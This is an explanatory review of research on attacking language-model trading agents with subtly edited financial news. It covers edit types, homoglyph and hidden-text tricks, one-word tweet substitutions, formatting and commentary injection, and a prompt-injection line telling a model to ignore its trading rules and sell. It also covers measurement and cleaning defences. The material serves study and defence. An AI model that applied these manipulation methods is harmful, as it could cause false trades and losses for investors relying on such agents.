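# Small edits to financial news that mislead language-model trading agents

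## How a language-model trading agent turns news into trades

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. A trading agent is a system in which such a model reads market data and text, chiefly news, company filings and social posts, and decides whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. Earlier automated traders worked mostly from numbers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *FinMem* that learning programs of that generation often reduced an article to a sentiment score because the full text was too unwieldy to learn from. A language model reads the article itself, so the exact wording can affect the trade.

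Someone can therefore try to mislead such an agent without making up a story, by making a subtle edit to a genuine news item. A subtle edit changes one thing, such as the cause of a profit rise, a figure or the tone. The edited item stays close to the original and just as plausible, but it implies something different about the price.

Retail customers can already give these agents real money. In May 2026, Robinhood, a US brokerage app, began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a model calls outside services. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes an agent that can read balances, positions and order history and trade stocks on its own from a separate account. The customer is responsible for every trade. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out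 trading agents to millions*, the company extended ready-made agents, running on OpenAI or Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through the earlier tool. eToro, Public and Coinbase also accept customers' agents over MCP.

Interactive Brokers introduced automated trading more slowly. Estado de Minas reported in *Interactive Brokers abre conectividade de IA para qualquer ferramenta* (2026) that in July clients still had to review each instruction the model drafted and convert it into an order themselves. Bulusu reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (2026) that by 22 October connected models could submit orders without approval for each trade. Robinhood lets customers choose whether to confirm orders. If they turn confirmation off,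 nobody looks at the news behind an order before it goes through.

### From headline to order

Yu and colleagues built the trading agent FinMem in 2023. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *INVESTORBENCH*, extended it into a test environment for stocks, cryptocurrencies and exchange-traded funds. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, used the InvestorBench agent in their attack experiments, which makes it a good example here. The agent has four modules around its language model. The perception module turns raw market data into a form the model can read, the profile module sets out the model's role and the asset it trades, the memory module stores and retrieves past information, and the action module produces the order.

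Li and colleagues show part of one agent's memory for Tesla on 5 March 2021, including a story that the company was losing US market share to Ford's Mustang Mach-E. That story can serve as an example of how an agent turns news into trades.

The article arrives through a news feed, alongside daily prices and company reports. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, labels it negative. A language model also condenses it into a few investment insights: established carmakers are now competing in electric vehicles, and Tesla's growth in the US may suffer. This summary goes into memory, so a change to the article's meaning has an effect only if it carries through to the summary. The labels are not always sensible. The same memory holds a story about a Banksy artwork that someone burned and sold as a digital token, which GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled positive.

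Memory has three layers. Daily news goes into the shallow one, quarterly reports into the intermediate one and annual reports into the deep one. When the day's trading question comes in, the system scores each stored item and passes on the best few from each layer; Yu and colleagues used five per layer in their main experiments, so 15 items in all. The score is a plain sum:

score = recency + relevancy + importance

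Recency for a news item *d* days old is e^(−*d*/14), which falls to 0.37 after two weeks. The 14 becomes 90 for quarterly reports and 365 for annual reports. Relevancy measures how similar the item is to the trading question, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The system sets an item's starting importance at random to 40, 60 or 80 points, with odds that depend on the layer (80% of news items get 40). A news item's importance then shrinks by a tenth each day. The system rescales large values so that no part of the sum exceeds 1. It deletes an item once its importance drops below 5 points or its recency below 0.05. A news item that starts at 40 points therefore lasts about 20 days, unless the system credits it with a successful trade, which adds 5 points. An item that gains enough points moves to a deeper layer, where its recency returns to 1.

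No term in that sum depends on whether the item is true or who published it. A lightly edited article shares most of its words with the original, so it would probably score about as well on relevancy and reach the model about as often.

The model then receives the retrieved items, the recent price record and its profile, which describes it as an experienced investor with a given tolerance for risk. In FinMem's adaptive setting, the profile switches to a lower risk tolerance when the return over a few days is negative. The model responds with a decision, a reason and the identifiers of the memory items that most influenced the decision. A separate step, extended reflection, reviews several days of these responses and stores the result in the deep layer of memory. A conclusion that the model drew from a bad item can therefore remain in memory after the item is gone.

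In the last step, the agent chooses an order once per trading day, and a validation tool restricts its answer to buy, sell or hold. On 5 March 2021, Tesla's price was falling sharply while most of the text in the agents' memory was neutral or positive. Agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1-preview, consistently chose to sell, drawing on price momentum and their own earlier reflections. Agents running on two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-67B, gave answers that varied when Li and colleagues repeated the trial.

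Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simpler agent in 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They argue that a slower, many-step agent loses whatever advantage the news offered. Their agent also chooses how many shares to trade and at what prices to exit. It has no memory and decides only from that day's inputs, so a misleading item does not carry over into later decisions.

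### What the agent cannot see

Li and colleagues describe trading as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must act without observing the state of the market directly. That state includes how demand for Tesla's cars is really developing and what other investors are about to do. The agent observes prices, which reflect the state imperfectly, and text in which other people describe parts of it. Each day it estimates the state from these, acts, receives the day's profit or loss, and revises its estimate.

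Formally, the market state has an observable and an unobservable part. Each day the agent receives an observation *O*, updates its reflection *B*, and picks an action according to its prompt. It aims to maximize the expected sum of α^*t* × *R*, where *R* is the profit or loss on day *t* and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later days count.

A subtle edit enters at *O*. In a simulation that replays historical prices, the edit changes the agent's beliefs about the market but not the prices. The agent has no direct way to notice the edit, because it would need to see the hidden state to do so. A losing trade is only weak evidence of an edit, because sound inferences also lose money on some days.

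All this assumes that the model has no information about the future, which may not be true with older test data. *StockBench* (2025), a later benchmark, criticises InvestorBench for trading one stock at a time on data that end in 2021, which raises the possibility that the outcomes were in the models' training data. InvestorBench's stock data do end in May 2021, but its cryptocurrency data run to November 2023. A model that can partly recall from its training how Tesla's stock performed during the test period has less need of the news, so the test could make it look harder to mislead than it would be in live trading.

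### Measuring the effect of misleading text

Researchers run the same agent twice over the same period, once with only genuine news (the clean run) and once with misleading items added to the pool it retrieves from (the attacked run). Liu and colleagues then compute an exposure rate, the share of retrieved items that are planted, and an attack success rate, the share of decisions that differ from the clean run's decision at the same point.

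Cumulative return and maximum drawdown measure an agent's financial performance. Cumulative return is the total percentage gain or loss over the test period. FinMem and InvestorBench approximate it by taking the natural logarithm of the next closing price divided by today's, multiplying that by the day's decision, and adding up the results for all days. When daily price moves are small, this sum is close to the ordinary percentage return. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak, as a share of that peak.

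In an invented example, an agent starts with $1,000 and retrieves five news items a day. It earns the stock's move to the next close if it buys, the opposite of that move if it sells, and nothing if it holds.

| Day | Close, then next close | Planted items (of 5) | Clean decision | Attacked decision | Clean portfolio | Attacked portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 102 | 1 | buy | buy | $1,020 | $1,020 |
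| 2 | 102, 101 | 3 | buy | sell | $1,010 | $1,030 |
| 3 | 101, 103 | 2 | hold | hold | $1,010 | $1,030 |
| 4 | 103, 100 | 2 | sell | buy | $1,039 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 100, 102 | 1 | buy | buy | $1,060 | $1,020 |

Nine of the 25 retrieved items are planted, so the exposure rate is 36%. Decisions differ between the clean and attacked runs on two days out of five, so the attack success rate is 40%. The clean run ends up 6.0% with a maximum drawdown of 1.0%, and the attacked run ends up 2.0% with a maximum drawdown of 2.9%.

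On day 2, the planted items turned a buy into a sell, the price fell, and the agent made money from being misled. If that had been the only change, the attacked run would have finished up 8.1%, ahead of the clean run. The attack success rate counts changed decisions whether they help or hurt, while the return over a short period depends a good deal on luck.

Studies also differ in what they count as a change. Liu and colleagues compare only the decisions. Wang and Saxena compare both the action and the number of shares, so they count an attack as successful even if the agent still buys but buys fewer shares. The same behaviour would give a higher success rate under Wang and Saxena's rule, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

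A language model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are, and above zero, two clean runs can produce different decisions. Wang and Saxena limit this randomness by taking the clean decision at temperature 0 and the attacked ones at 0.1. Yu and colleagues ran FinMem at 0.7, and Li and colleagues ran InvestorBench at 0.6. At settings like those, part of any attack success rate may be noise, and a second clean run is the obvious way to measure it.

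Returns vary widely even without an attacker. On Tesla stock, InvestorBench agents gained 45.9% with GPT-4o and lost 6.7% with Palmyra-Fin-70B, a model specialised for finance. Yu and colleagues reported that FinMem gained 61.8% on Tesla over six months in which the stock lost 18.6%. This probably overstates FinMem's performance, because they reported the result for whichever risk setting did best in the test period itself.

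### Subtle edits, invented news and prompt injection

The Tesla memory of March 2021 also held a story that the company's registrations in Germany had risen 78% in a year. A subtle edit might keep the 78% but attribute the rise to an expiring subsidy instead of strong demand. Invented news might report a German recall that never happened. Prompt injection would leave the facts unchanged and add a line telling the model to ignore its trading rules and sell.

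A trading agent is instructed to act on news, so false information does not have to override its instructions, as prompt injection does. Wang and Saxena tested both attacks on 15 US stocks, counting an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action or the quantity traded. The average success rate was 14% for prompt injection and 62% for fabricated news. Their explanation is that a model with a clear trading goal will not abandon it because of a stray sentence. That seems right for the agent they built, but they tested only one simple design, and they invented their false news items rather than editing real articles.

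Some experiments combine news edits with other kinds of manipulation. Liu and colleagues edit news items but also change the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) to induce biases such as overconfidence. Changing the prompt requires access to the agent itself and is closer to prompt injection than to editing news.

The best-known case of invented news in markets predates these agents. On 23 April 2013, a group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena report that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Accounts differ on how fast prices fell, so "within minutes" is a safer description.

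The tweet had its effect because of the account that posted it, and a denial could settle whether the explosions had happened. A company's press office can deny much less of a story that reports a real 78% rise but gives the wrong reason for it.

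## The kinds of edit that change what a news item implies

Researchers sort edits to financial news by which part of the item changes. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four types of edit (reversed direction, altered figure, shifted tone and replaced cause). They used these to build RFC-BENCH, a set of 1,826 genuine news items, each paired with an edited version. They chose the four types after working out how thirteen kinds of financial deception from an earlier survey, such as pump-and-dump schemes, mislead people. Liu and colleagues kept these types and added a figure from the wrong period, a swapped financial concept and a wrong entity. Several people worked on both projects, and the instructions for some of the edits are nearly identical, so the longer list does not independently confirm the shorter one.

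### Seven edits to one paragraph

Here is an invented news item about an invented pump maker, Brantholm:

> Brantholm's revenue rose 8% in the second quarter, to $2.16bn from $2.00bn a year earlier, because of strong demand from water utilities. The pump maker expects a further modest rise in the second half.

Suppose also that Brantholm's first-quarter revenue rose 3%, from $1.90bn to $1.96bn, that its second-quarter net income (profit after all costs and taxes) was $216m, and that it has a rival called Ostrey.

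| Edit | What stays fixed | What changes | Edited wording | What an investor would wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | Company, period, the 8% | Every good sign becomes a bad one | "fell 8%, to $1.84bn from $2.00bn", "weak demand", "a further modest fall" | The business is shrinking |
| Altered figure | Direction, cause, company, period | The size of the rise | "rose 12%, to $2.24bn from $2.00bn" | Brantholm is growing half as fast again as it really is |
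| Shifted tone | Every figure, name and event | The strength of the language | "rose a remarkable 8%" | The result was better than informed people expected |
| Replaced cause | The result and every figure | The reason for the result | "because of favourable exchange rates" | Growth will stop when currencies stop moving |
| Figure from the wrong period | The words "second quarter", the direction | The figures, which belong to the first quarter | "rose 3% in the second quarter, to $1.96bn from $1.90bn" | Growth is still slow, when it has in fact picked up |
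| Swapped concept | Every figure and date, the company | The measure that the figures describe | "Brantholm's net income rose 8%" | Brantholm earns ten times its real profit |
| Wrong entity | Every figure and date | The company | "Ostrey's revenue rose 8%" | Ostrey is the one gaining customers |

Reversing the direction of a change means altering the figures as well as the verb. "Fell 8%, to $2.16bn from $2.00bn" describes a rise as a fall. Swapping the two revenue figures still leaves the percentage wrong, because a fall from $2.16bn to $2.00bn is 7.4%. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write their edits, and it sometimes made this kind of mistake. In one failed rewrite, Barclays "lowered" its price target for the manufacturer 3M from $164 to $170. In another, which they did use to test models, Nvidia's shares fell more than 1,200% over three years, although a share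 cannot lose more than 100% of its value.

A figure from the wrong period can be a genuine number. "$1.96bn" appears in a real Brantholm report, so a careless check would confirm the edited item. The rules that Liu and colleagues published do not guarantee that the number is genuine, because the rewriting model receives only the article and has to supply values that could plausibly belong to another quarter. If it makes them up, the result is an altered figure.

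The swapped concept in the table is crude, and anyone who knows Brantholm would notice it. A swap is harder to notice when the two measures are close in size, as net income and operating income (profit before interest and tax) often are. Some swaps may not change the meaning at all. One of Liu and colleagues' examples replaces "net income" with "profit", and many financial writers use the two terms interchangeably.

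Liu and colleagues' wrong-entity edits also include those that confuse a parent company with its subsidiary, or two product lines or regions of the same company. If an edit changed "Brantholm's revenue" to "Brantholm's European revenue", the investor would still be looking at the right share but would misunderstand where the growth came from.

### When the numbers give the edit away

The three figures in the Brantholm item are tied together by one equation:

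later revenue = earlier revenue × (1 + growth rate)

In the original, $2.00bn × 1.08 = $2.16bn. If an editor changes only the rate, from 8% to 12%, the result should be $2.24bn, but the figure in the text is still $2.16bn. A reader can detect this contradiction from the item alone by redoing the calculation.

If the editor also changes the second revenue figure to $2.24bn, the contradiction disappears. The editor could instead leave $2.16bn alone and lower the earlier figure to $1.93bn, which also gives growth of 12%. Neither version contradicts itself, so a reader would need Brantholm's own accounts or another report of the same results to catch the edit. Changing $2.16bn to $2.24bn increases revenue by only 3.7% but raises the growth rate by half.

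Short items are easier to edit consistently because they contain fewer figures. If the item had also given the net income of $216m and a profit margin of 10%, raising revenue to $2.24bn would have reduced the margin implied by the figures to 9.6%, and the editor would have had to change the net income or the stated margin as well. Checking the arithmetic usually won't reveal a replaced cause, since no calculation connects water utilities to 8%.

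### Why small changes in wording can change the meaning so much

The Brantholm item has 34 words, counting each figure as one. The altered-figure edit replaces two of them and the reversal replaces four. A reporter could also write that sales at the pump maker grew from $2.00bn to $2.16bn in the three months to June, helped by orders from water companies. That version changes most of the wording but almost none of the meaning, so a measure of one kind of change can be a poor guide to the other.

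Software that measures similarity of meaning does not fully solve this. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text. The models generally captured numerical detail poorly, such as the difference between market share growth of 2% and of 20%. FinMem's relevancy score may have the same weakness because it comes from embeddings.

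Jiang and colleagues explain the gap between wording and meaning in terms of what readers commit to when they accept a text. They draw on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of common ground, the body of claims that people in a conversation accept for the purposes of that conversation. To assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. A reader who accepts the Brantholm item accepts two revenue figures, a reason they differ and the company's reported expectations. The reader then combines these claims with general knowledge about business to draw further conclusions, for instance that utilities will probably keep buying pumps.

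Many of these commitments depend on small words. Jiang and colleagues mention edits that turn a possibility into a certainty or a sequence into a cause. For example, "Revenue rose after the company raised prices" commits the reader to an order of events. If "after" becomes "because", the reader also accepts that customers tolerated the higher prices, and may expect another increase to raise revenue again.

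In a rough forecast, replacing the cause of growth can matter about as much as altering the growth figure. An investor who believes that demand produced the 8% might assume the same growth next year and forecast second-quarter revenue of $2.33bn. If the investor believes that exchange rates produced it and will not move again, the forecast stays at $2.16bn. Replacing the cause therefore lowers the forecast by about $0.17bn, even though the figures in the news item stay the same. Altering the figure to 12% raises the forecast from $2.33bn to $2.51bn, or by about $0.18bn, if the investor assumes another 12% next year. Analysts use better methods, but they also have to decide whether growth will last.

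### Framing and tone

Rewording a description can change people's choices even when the stated facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. When another 155 students were given the same choice worded in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first option, only 22% chose that option.

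Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to avoid risk when they see gains and accept it when they see losses, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A company's results can have several reference points. Revenue growth of 8% is a gain on last year, but if analysts had forecast 10%, it is also two percentage points short. A reporter can truthfully lead with either comparison. Calling the 8% "remarkable" suggests a low reference point without stating one.

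Their work is also relevant to edits that remove a hedge. When they offered a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, 78% of respondents chose the sure $30. When they divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, only 42% of another group chose the 25% chance of $30. People seem to give certainty extra weight, so for human readers at least, changing "may" to "will" could matter more than an equal change in probability in the middle of the scale.

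Of the seven edits, only the tone edit comes close to what Tversky and Kahneman tested. The two versions of their disease problem describe identical outcomes, while the other six edits change a claim about the world. An investor who reacts to one of those six is responding to different information and need not be irrational. Another limit is that their subjects were people, and a language model may react differently.

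Word lists made for other fields can misjudge the tone of financial text. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested a list of negative words that researchers had often used to measure tone, which was built at Harvard for psychology and sociology. In 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008, 73.8% of the words counted as negative were not usually negative in finance. "Tax", "cost" and "liability" are ordinary accounting terms, and "vice" mostly came from "vice-president". Loughran and McDonald made their own list of 2,337 negative words, including "litigation" and "misstatement".

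Companies whose reports contained a larger share of words from the new list tended to have lower returns, relative to the market, over the four trading days starting with the filing. The simple Harvard count did not show this pattern, but the two lists gave similar results once Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to very common words. They found no evidence that either measure predicted returns after those four days. Lists of positive words had been less useful in earlier research, probably because companies often put bad news in positive words, as in "did not benefit", which a word counter would score as good news.

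Loughran and McDonald's results show that tone carries information about a company, which gives a reader or a model some reason to respond to it. They do not show how far a tone edit alone would move a price, because Loughran and McDonald did not change the tone of a report while keeping its facts the same. A company facing a lawsuit uses more negative words as a result, and investors may react to the lawsuit itself.

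### How subtle the edits are

Researchers call these edits subtle or minor, which describes the change in wording better than the change in meaning. Jiang's and Liu's teams both instructed the rewriting model to reverse every market implication in an article. Jiang's team says this leaves the factual content alone, but one of their examples changes a fact by turning "rose by 5%" into "fell by 5%".

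In another of their examples, a JPMorgan analyst cuts his rating on Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, and the shares fall. In the edited version, he raises the rating and the shares jump. Most of the words are unchanged, but the upgrade never happened. The item therefore differs little from invented news, except that its names and sentence structure come from a real article.

The published rules also require large changes to figures. Every number has to change, apart from dates and other time references. A rise in a company's revenue or share price has to become at least one and a half times as large or less than half as large, and dollar amounts should move by roughly 50% or more. Brantholm's 8% would have to become at least 12% or less than 4%, and its revenue of $2.16bn would have to become about $3.24bn or more, or $1.08bn or less. The edit in the table moves revenue by only 3.7%, which is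 too small to satisfy the rule.

Jiang and colleagues give an example based on a real story. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, planned a $3.2bn bond, the largest of its kind that year, ahead of a $2.75bn deal by the delivery company DoorDash. The edited version raises Alibaba's bond to $5.1bn and DoorDash's to $4.3bn, so the ranking still holds, and cuts the share of the money meant for cloud computing from nearly 80% to nearly 35%. The edited paragraph reads well and is internally consistent, but the DoorDash deal was already public, and anyone who looked it up would find the error.

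Edits that are minor in the everyday sense, such as removing a hedge or consistently changing figures by a few percent, would be a plausible new cause of changes in an agent's trades. Liu and colleagues report a single attack success rate for all their types of edit combined, so their result does not show whether edits this small would have that effect. Some of the effect they measured may come from edits that reverse a story and give the agent a false reason to sell.

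### Whether a change of tone is misinformation

Jiang's and Liu's teams both do not allow a tone edit to change any fact. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless class the result as misinformation. One example pair they show to models is about Glaukos, an eye-care company that raised its revenue guidance after record sales. They label the original "true" and a version that praises the company's "impressive resilience" as "false", although both include the raised guidance.

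The benchmark's reviewers found tone edits the hardest to judge. A financial expert who checked a sample approved 38 of 47 tone edits (81%), compared with 93% to 96% for the other types. Two annotators then judged whether each rewrite followed the rules, and agreed on 85% of the tone edits and 96% to 98% of the others. After the remaining disputes were settled, 80% of the tone edits stayed in the benchmark, the lowest share of any type. Even people trained on the same instructions disagree about where stronger language becomes a different claim. The reviewers were checking whether edits followed the rules, so these figures do not measure how many readers a tone edit would mislead.

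Some of the published examples clearly change a news item's content as well as its tone. In one, experts who thought a policy might squeeze margins and potentially cause losses now warn of a possible bankruptcy crisis. Losses and bankruptcy are different events, so the edit changes the forecast. In another, experts who considered a stock among the most attractive now urge investors to put everything into it immediately, which is advice they did not give in the original.

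"Rose a remarkable 8%" is a harder case. If the item still carries a news agency's name, it misleads the reader about who made the judgement, because the agency never called the result remarkable. A detector that is given only the text cannot catch this. Whether the word also misleads about Brantholm depends on facts outside the item. "Remarkable" is fair comment if other pump makers grew 2%, but if they grew 12%, it gives a false picture of the company even though every figure in the item is correct.

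## Changes to single words, characters and number formats

The seven edits to the Brantholm item would mislead a person as well as a model. An editor can also target only the model, with a change that a human reader would overlook or consider meaningless. Researchers have tried near-synonyms, look-alike letters, text that a web browser does not display, and different ways of writing the same number.

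### One replaced word in a tweet

Some of this research is older than language-model agents. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes small changes to the price feed. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) used text to attack three neural networks (Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM), which take a stock's recent prices and tweets about it and predict whether it will rise or fall the next day.

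A Twitter user cannot change other people's tweets. Xie and colleagues therefore copied a genuine tweet, changed one word and added the copy to that day's pool as a quote tweet. This involves choosing a tweet, a word in it and a synonym for that word, and they treated the three choices as one optimization problem:

make the model's error as large as possible, subject to
tweets changed ≤ tweet budget,
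words changed in each tweet ≤ word budget,
one synonym for each changed word

If an attacker can replace one word in one tweet, ten tweets of 20 words each, with five synonyms per word, allow 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 different edits. The search uses the model's gradients, which measure how the error responds to a small change in the input, to avoid trying them all. Getting these gradients requires access to the model's internals. Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, says in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* that a manipulator needs no access to an investor's model or data, but the experiment did not test that claim.

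Xie and colleagues used 10,824 instances, each covering one stock on one day, from 88 stocks in 2014 and 2015. They trained on 9,416 and tested on 1,408. They attacked only test predictions that the model had got right, and the attack success rate is the share of those that became wrong. The table gives the rates for one replaced word in one added tweet. The joint search adjusts all three choices together, and the alternating search adjusts them in turn.

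| Model | Random change | Joint search | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

FinLSTM changed its prediction after 11.9% of random changes, so careful selection added only five to eight percentage points. Deleting a word instead of replacing it worked barely better than chance on that model. Allowing more changes raised the success rate only slightly. Some of the synonyms were also poor. In the published example, about a planned demerger at the mining company BHP, the substitute turns "filled in" into an unnatural phrase.

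Altering an existing tweet fooled Stocknet much more often than adding an edited copy, probably because adding a copy leaves the original in place. Suppose a model averages the scores of four tweets, +0.5, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, and predicts a rise if the result is above zero. The average is +0.075. If an edit changes the first tweet's score to −0.1, the average falls to −0.075 and the prediction changes. If the attacker instead adds a copy that scores −0.1, the average is +0.04 and the prediction does not change. Stocknet combines tweets in a more complicated way, but the original still affects its prediction. Someone who controls a news site or feed can therefore do more damage than someone who can only post.

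Xie and colleagues also simulated a $10,000 portfolio that bought the stocks Stocknet predicted would rise and sold them a day later. After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and about 43% with it, a difference of about $3,200. Few investors would have kept using a strategy that lost a quarter of their money on genuine tweets, so the simulation is weak evidence about how much an attack would cost a profitable trader.

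### Look-alike letters and hidden text

A computer stores each character as a number called a code point. The Latin A and the Cyrillic А look the same on screen but have different code points. Such characters are called homoglyphs, and a model may fail to recognise a company's name if a homoglyph replaces one of its letters. A web page can also contain text that the browser does not display but a program still reads.

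Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested both tricks on headlines about ten large US stocks. Their system is not quite a trading agent, because the language model does not choose the trades. It decides which company a headline concerns and scores the headline from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A fixed rule then combines the scores with a price forecast from a separate neural network:

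signal = *w*₁ × forecast price change + *w*₂ × average sentiment over seven days

The two weights add up to 1. The system buys when the signal is above a threshold and bets on a price fall when the signal is below the negative of that threshold. Because of the seven-day average, one day's headlines influence the signal for a week.

In the clean run, from February 2024 to April 2025, the system returned 19.2% with FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. A version that used only price forecasts returned 7.9%. For each attacked run, Rizvani and colleagues edited only the headlines about one stock on one day. They repeated this for every stock and every day with news.

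Look-alike letters in the company's name made FinBERT fail to match 99.1% of 6,012 headlines to the right stock. The system ignored those headlines, and its cumulative return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average. A hidden clause about losses and layoffs reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines and reduced the return by 3.18 percentage points on average.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a fall in annual returns of up to 17.7 points. That figure comes from the worst single trial, which used Tesla headlines from 28 February 2024, and it is the fall in cumulative return over 14 months rather than in annual return. In the trial that turned out best for the investor, the look-alike letters raised the return by 4.58 points.

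Both attacks did the most damage on the same day and caused exactly the same loss, although one removed Tesla's headlines and the other made them look negative. The system may have been so close to a threshold that day that losing any good news would have changed the trade. If so, an accidental gap in the news feed would have had the same effect as the look-alike letters, and the 17.7 points measure how fragile this trading rule is as well as how strong the attack is.

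Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with other models in mid-2025. They report nine models in all in their abstract but list ten in their results. The table shows five of them, and its last column gives the average size of the change in return, whether up or down.

| Model | Clean return | Headlines matched to the right stock, before and after look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Average change in return from look-alike letters |
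|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7%, 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5%, 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9%, 36.0% | 45.0% | 2.6 points |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9%, 11.2% | 85.0% | 3.9 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0%, 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 points |

The models trained for finance earned the most on clean news and were among the easiest to mislead. On clean news, FinBERT returned 2.4 points more than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but it lost more than that on average from one day of news with look-alike letters. An investor who expected even one such attack in 14 months would have done better with o3.

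The trading results for the nine models other than FinBERT may not have been measured independently of matching accuracy. For each of these models, the share of days on which the attack affected trading equals the drop in matching accuracy, to the first decimal place. These are different quantities, since a day can have many headlines and a missed headline doesn't always change a trade.

Newer models may still misread look-alike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models recognise many of these characters but not all. Most of the models failed to recognise one version of the digit 7 that people read easily. In a financial headline, a misread digit could matter more than a misread letter.

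An attacker would also have to get the edited headline into the feed, either at the publisher or somewhere between the publisher and the trader. Rizvani and colleagues consider this unlikely inside a professional data vendor. In their survey of 27 finance practitioners, 16 said such vendors prepare their news data. Even so, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade.

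### Number formats, order and commentary

An attacker may not need to disguise anything if a model reacts to how a page presents true numbers. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this with agents that set prices for a product instead of trading shares. Two or three simulated firms competed for 300 rounds. Each agent received its costs, the formula for customer demand and the prices from the last five rounds. The attacker could change only how one agent's market data appeared, by reformatting rivals' prices (such as "147 cents" for 1.47), reordering the list of firms or adding a sentence of market commentary.

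They measured the outcome with an index of the firms' average profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint maximum profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the firms earn what they would if each set its best price given the other's, and 1 when they earn as much as they could by setting prices together. With two firms, an index of about −1.9 means no profit. Lee and Park counted an attack as successful if it moved the index by more than 0.5 in either direction.

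Commentary had the largest effect. A single sentence claiming, without figures, that demand was weakening moved GPT-4o's index from 0.61 to −1.88. The average profit per firm fell from about 29 cents a round to less than one cent. The other firm saw only genuine data, but it cut its price in response. Neutral sentences in the same position had no clear effect in nine comparisons, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. Larger models were not consistently less affected. The sentence moved the index by 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.39 for the 14-billion version and 0.35 for the 72-billion version.

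The sentence was irrelevant only because the agents already had the exact demand formula. A trading agent has no such formula, and a report of weakening demand is the kind of news it should act on. Against a trading agent, this attack would be a false claim about the market, much like an edit that changes a news item's meaning.

The evidence on format and order is weaker. Writing rivals' prices in words hardly changed the index for GPT-4o (0.68 instead of 0.61) but lowered it from 0.59 to −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama-8B, a small open model, the seven format changes raised the index by 1.28 on average, meaning the firms earned more. Some of these changes also altered the information given, since rounding to one decimal place removed digits and showing four could reveal digits that the original left out.

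Some of these shifts could also be due to chance. Llama-8B scored −1.19 in one set of clean runs and 0.79 in another, a larger difference than the one Lee and Park attribute to format. With two firms, one of their "changed" orders was identical to the normal order, yet Qwen-7B's index shifted by 0.30, which their statistical test would count as significant.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which tested shopping agents, supports the view that GPT-4o is mostly unaffected by number formats. GPT-4o treated a rating of 4.8 out of 5 the same as 9.6 out of 10, and 25% the same as "1 in 4". But telling it that nine in ten buyers kept a product, rather than that one in ten returned it, had an effect equivalent to a 22.3% difference in price. This resembles the framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman found in people.

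### What text cleaning can remove

Text cleaning converts a news item to a standard form before the model reads it. It works well when there is only one correct form to restore, as with a price of 1.47, but a sentence about Brantholm's sales can have many correct forms.

| Change | Whether cleaning removes it |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic look-alikes in a company name | Yes, if the cleaner lists each look-alike and its Latin equivalent |
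| Hidden text | Partly, depending on how the page hides it |
| Dollar signs and prices in cents | Yes |
| Prices in words, changed order | Not with Lee and Park's cleaner, though a stricter one could convert and sort them |
| Added commentary | Yes, if it has a label, but genuine commentary goes too |
| Near-synonyms, gain or loss wording | No |
| Changed cause, figure or tone | No |

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a text cleaner that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters. It stopped every look-alike attack they had tested and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could switch to characters it does not cover. Some of these have legitimate uses. For example, a vertical bar can pass for a lowercase L, but genuine headlines use it as a separator.

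Unicode, the standard that assigns code points, has normalization procedures, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as combining or decomposing sequences of characters. These procedures do not convert a Cyrillic A to a Latin A, because Unicode treats the two as different letters, so a system also needs a list of look-alikes.

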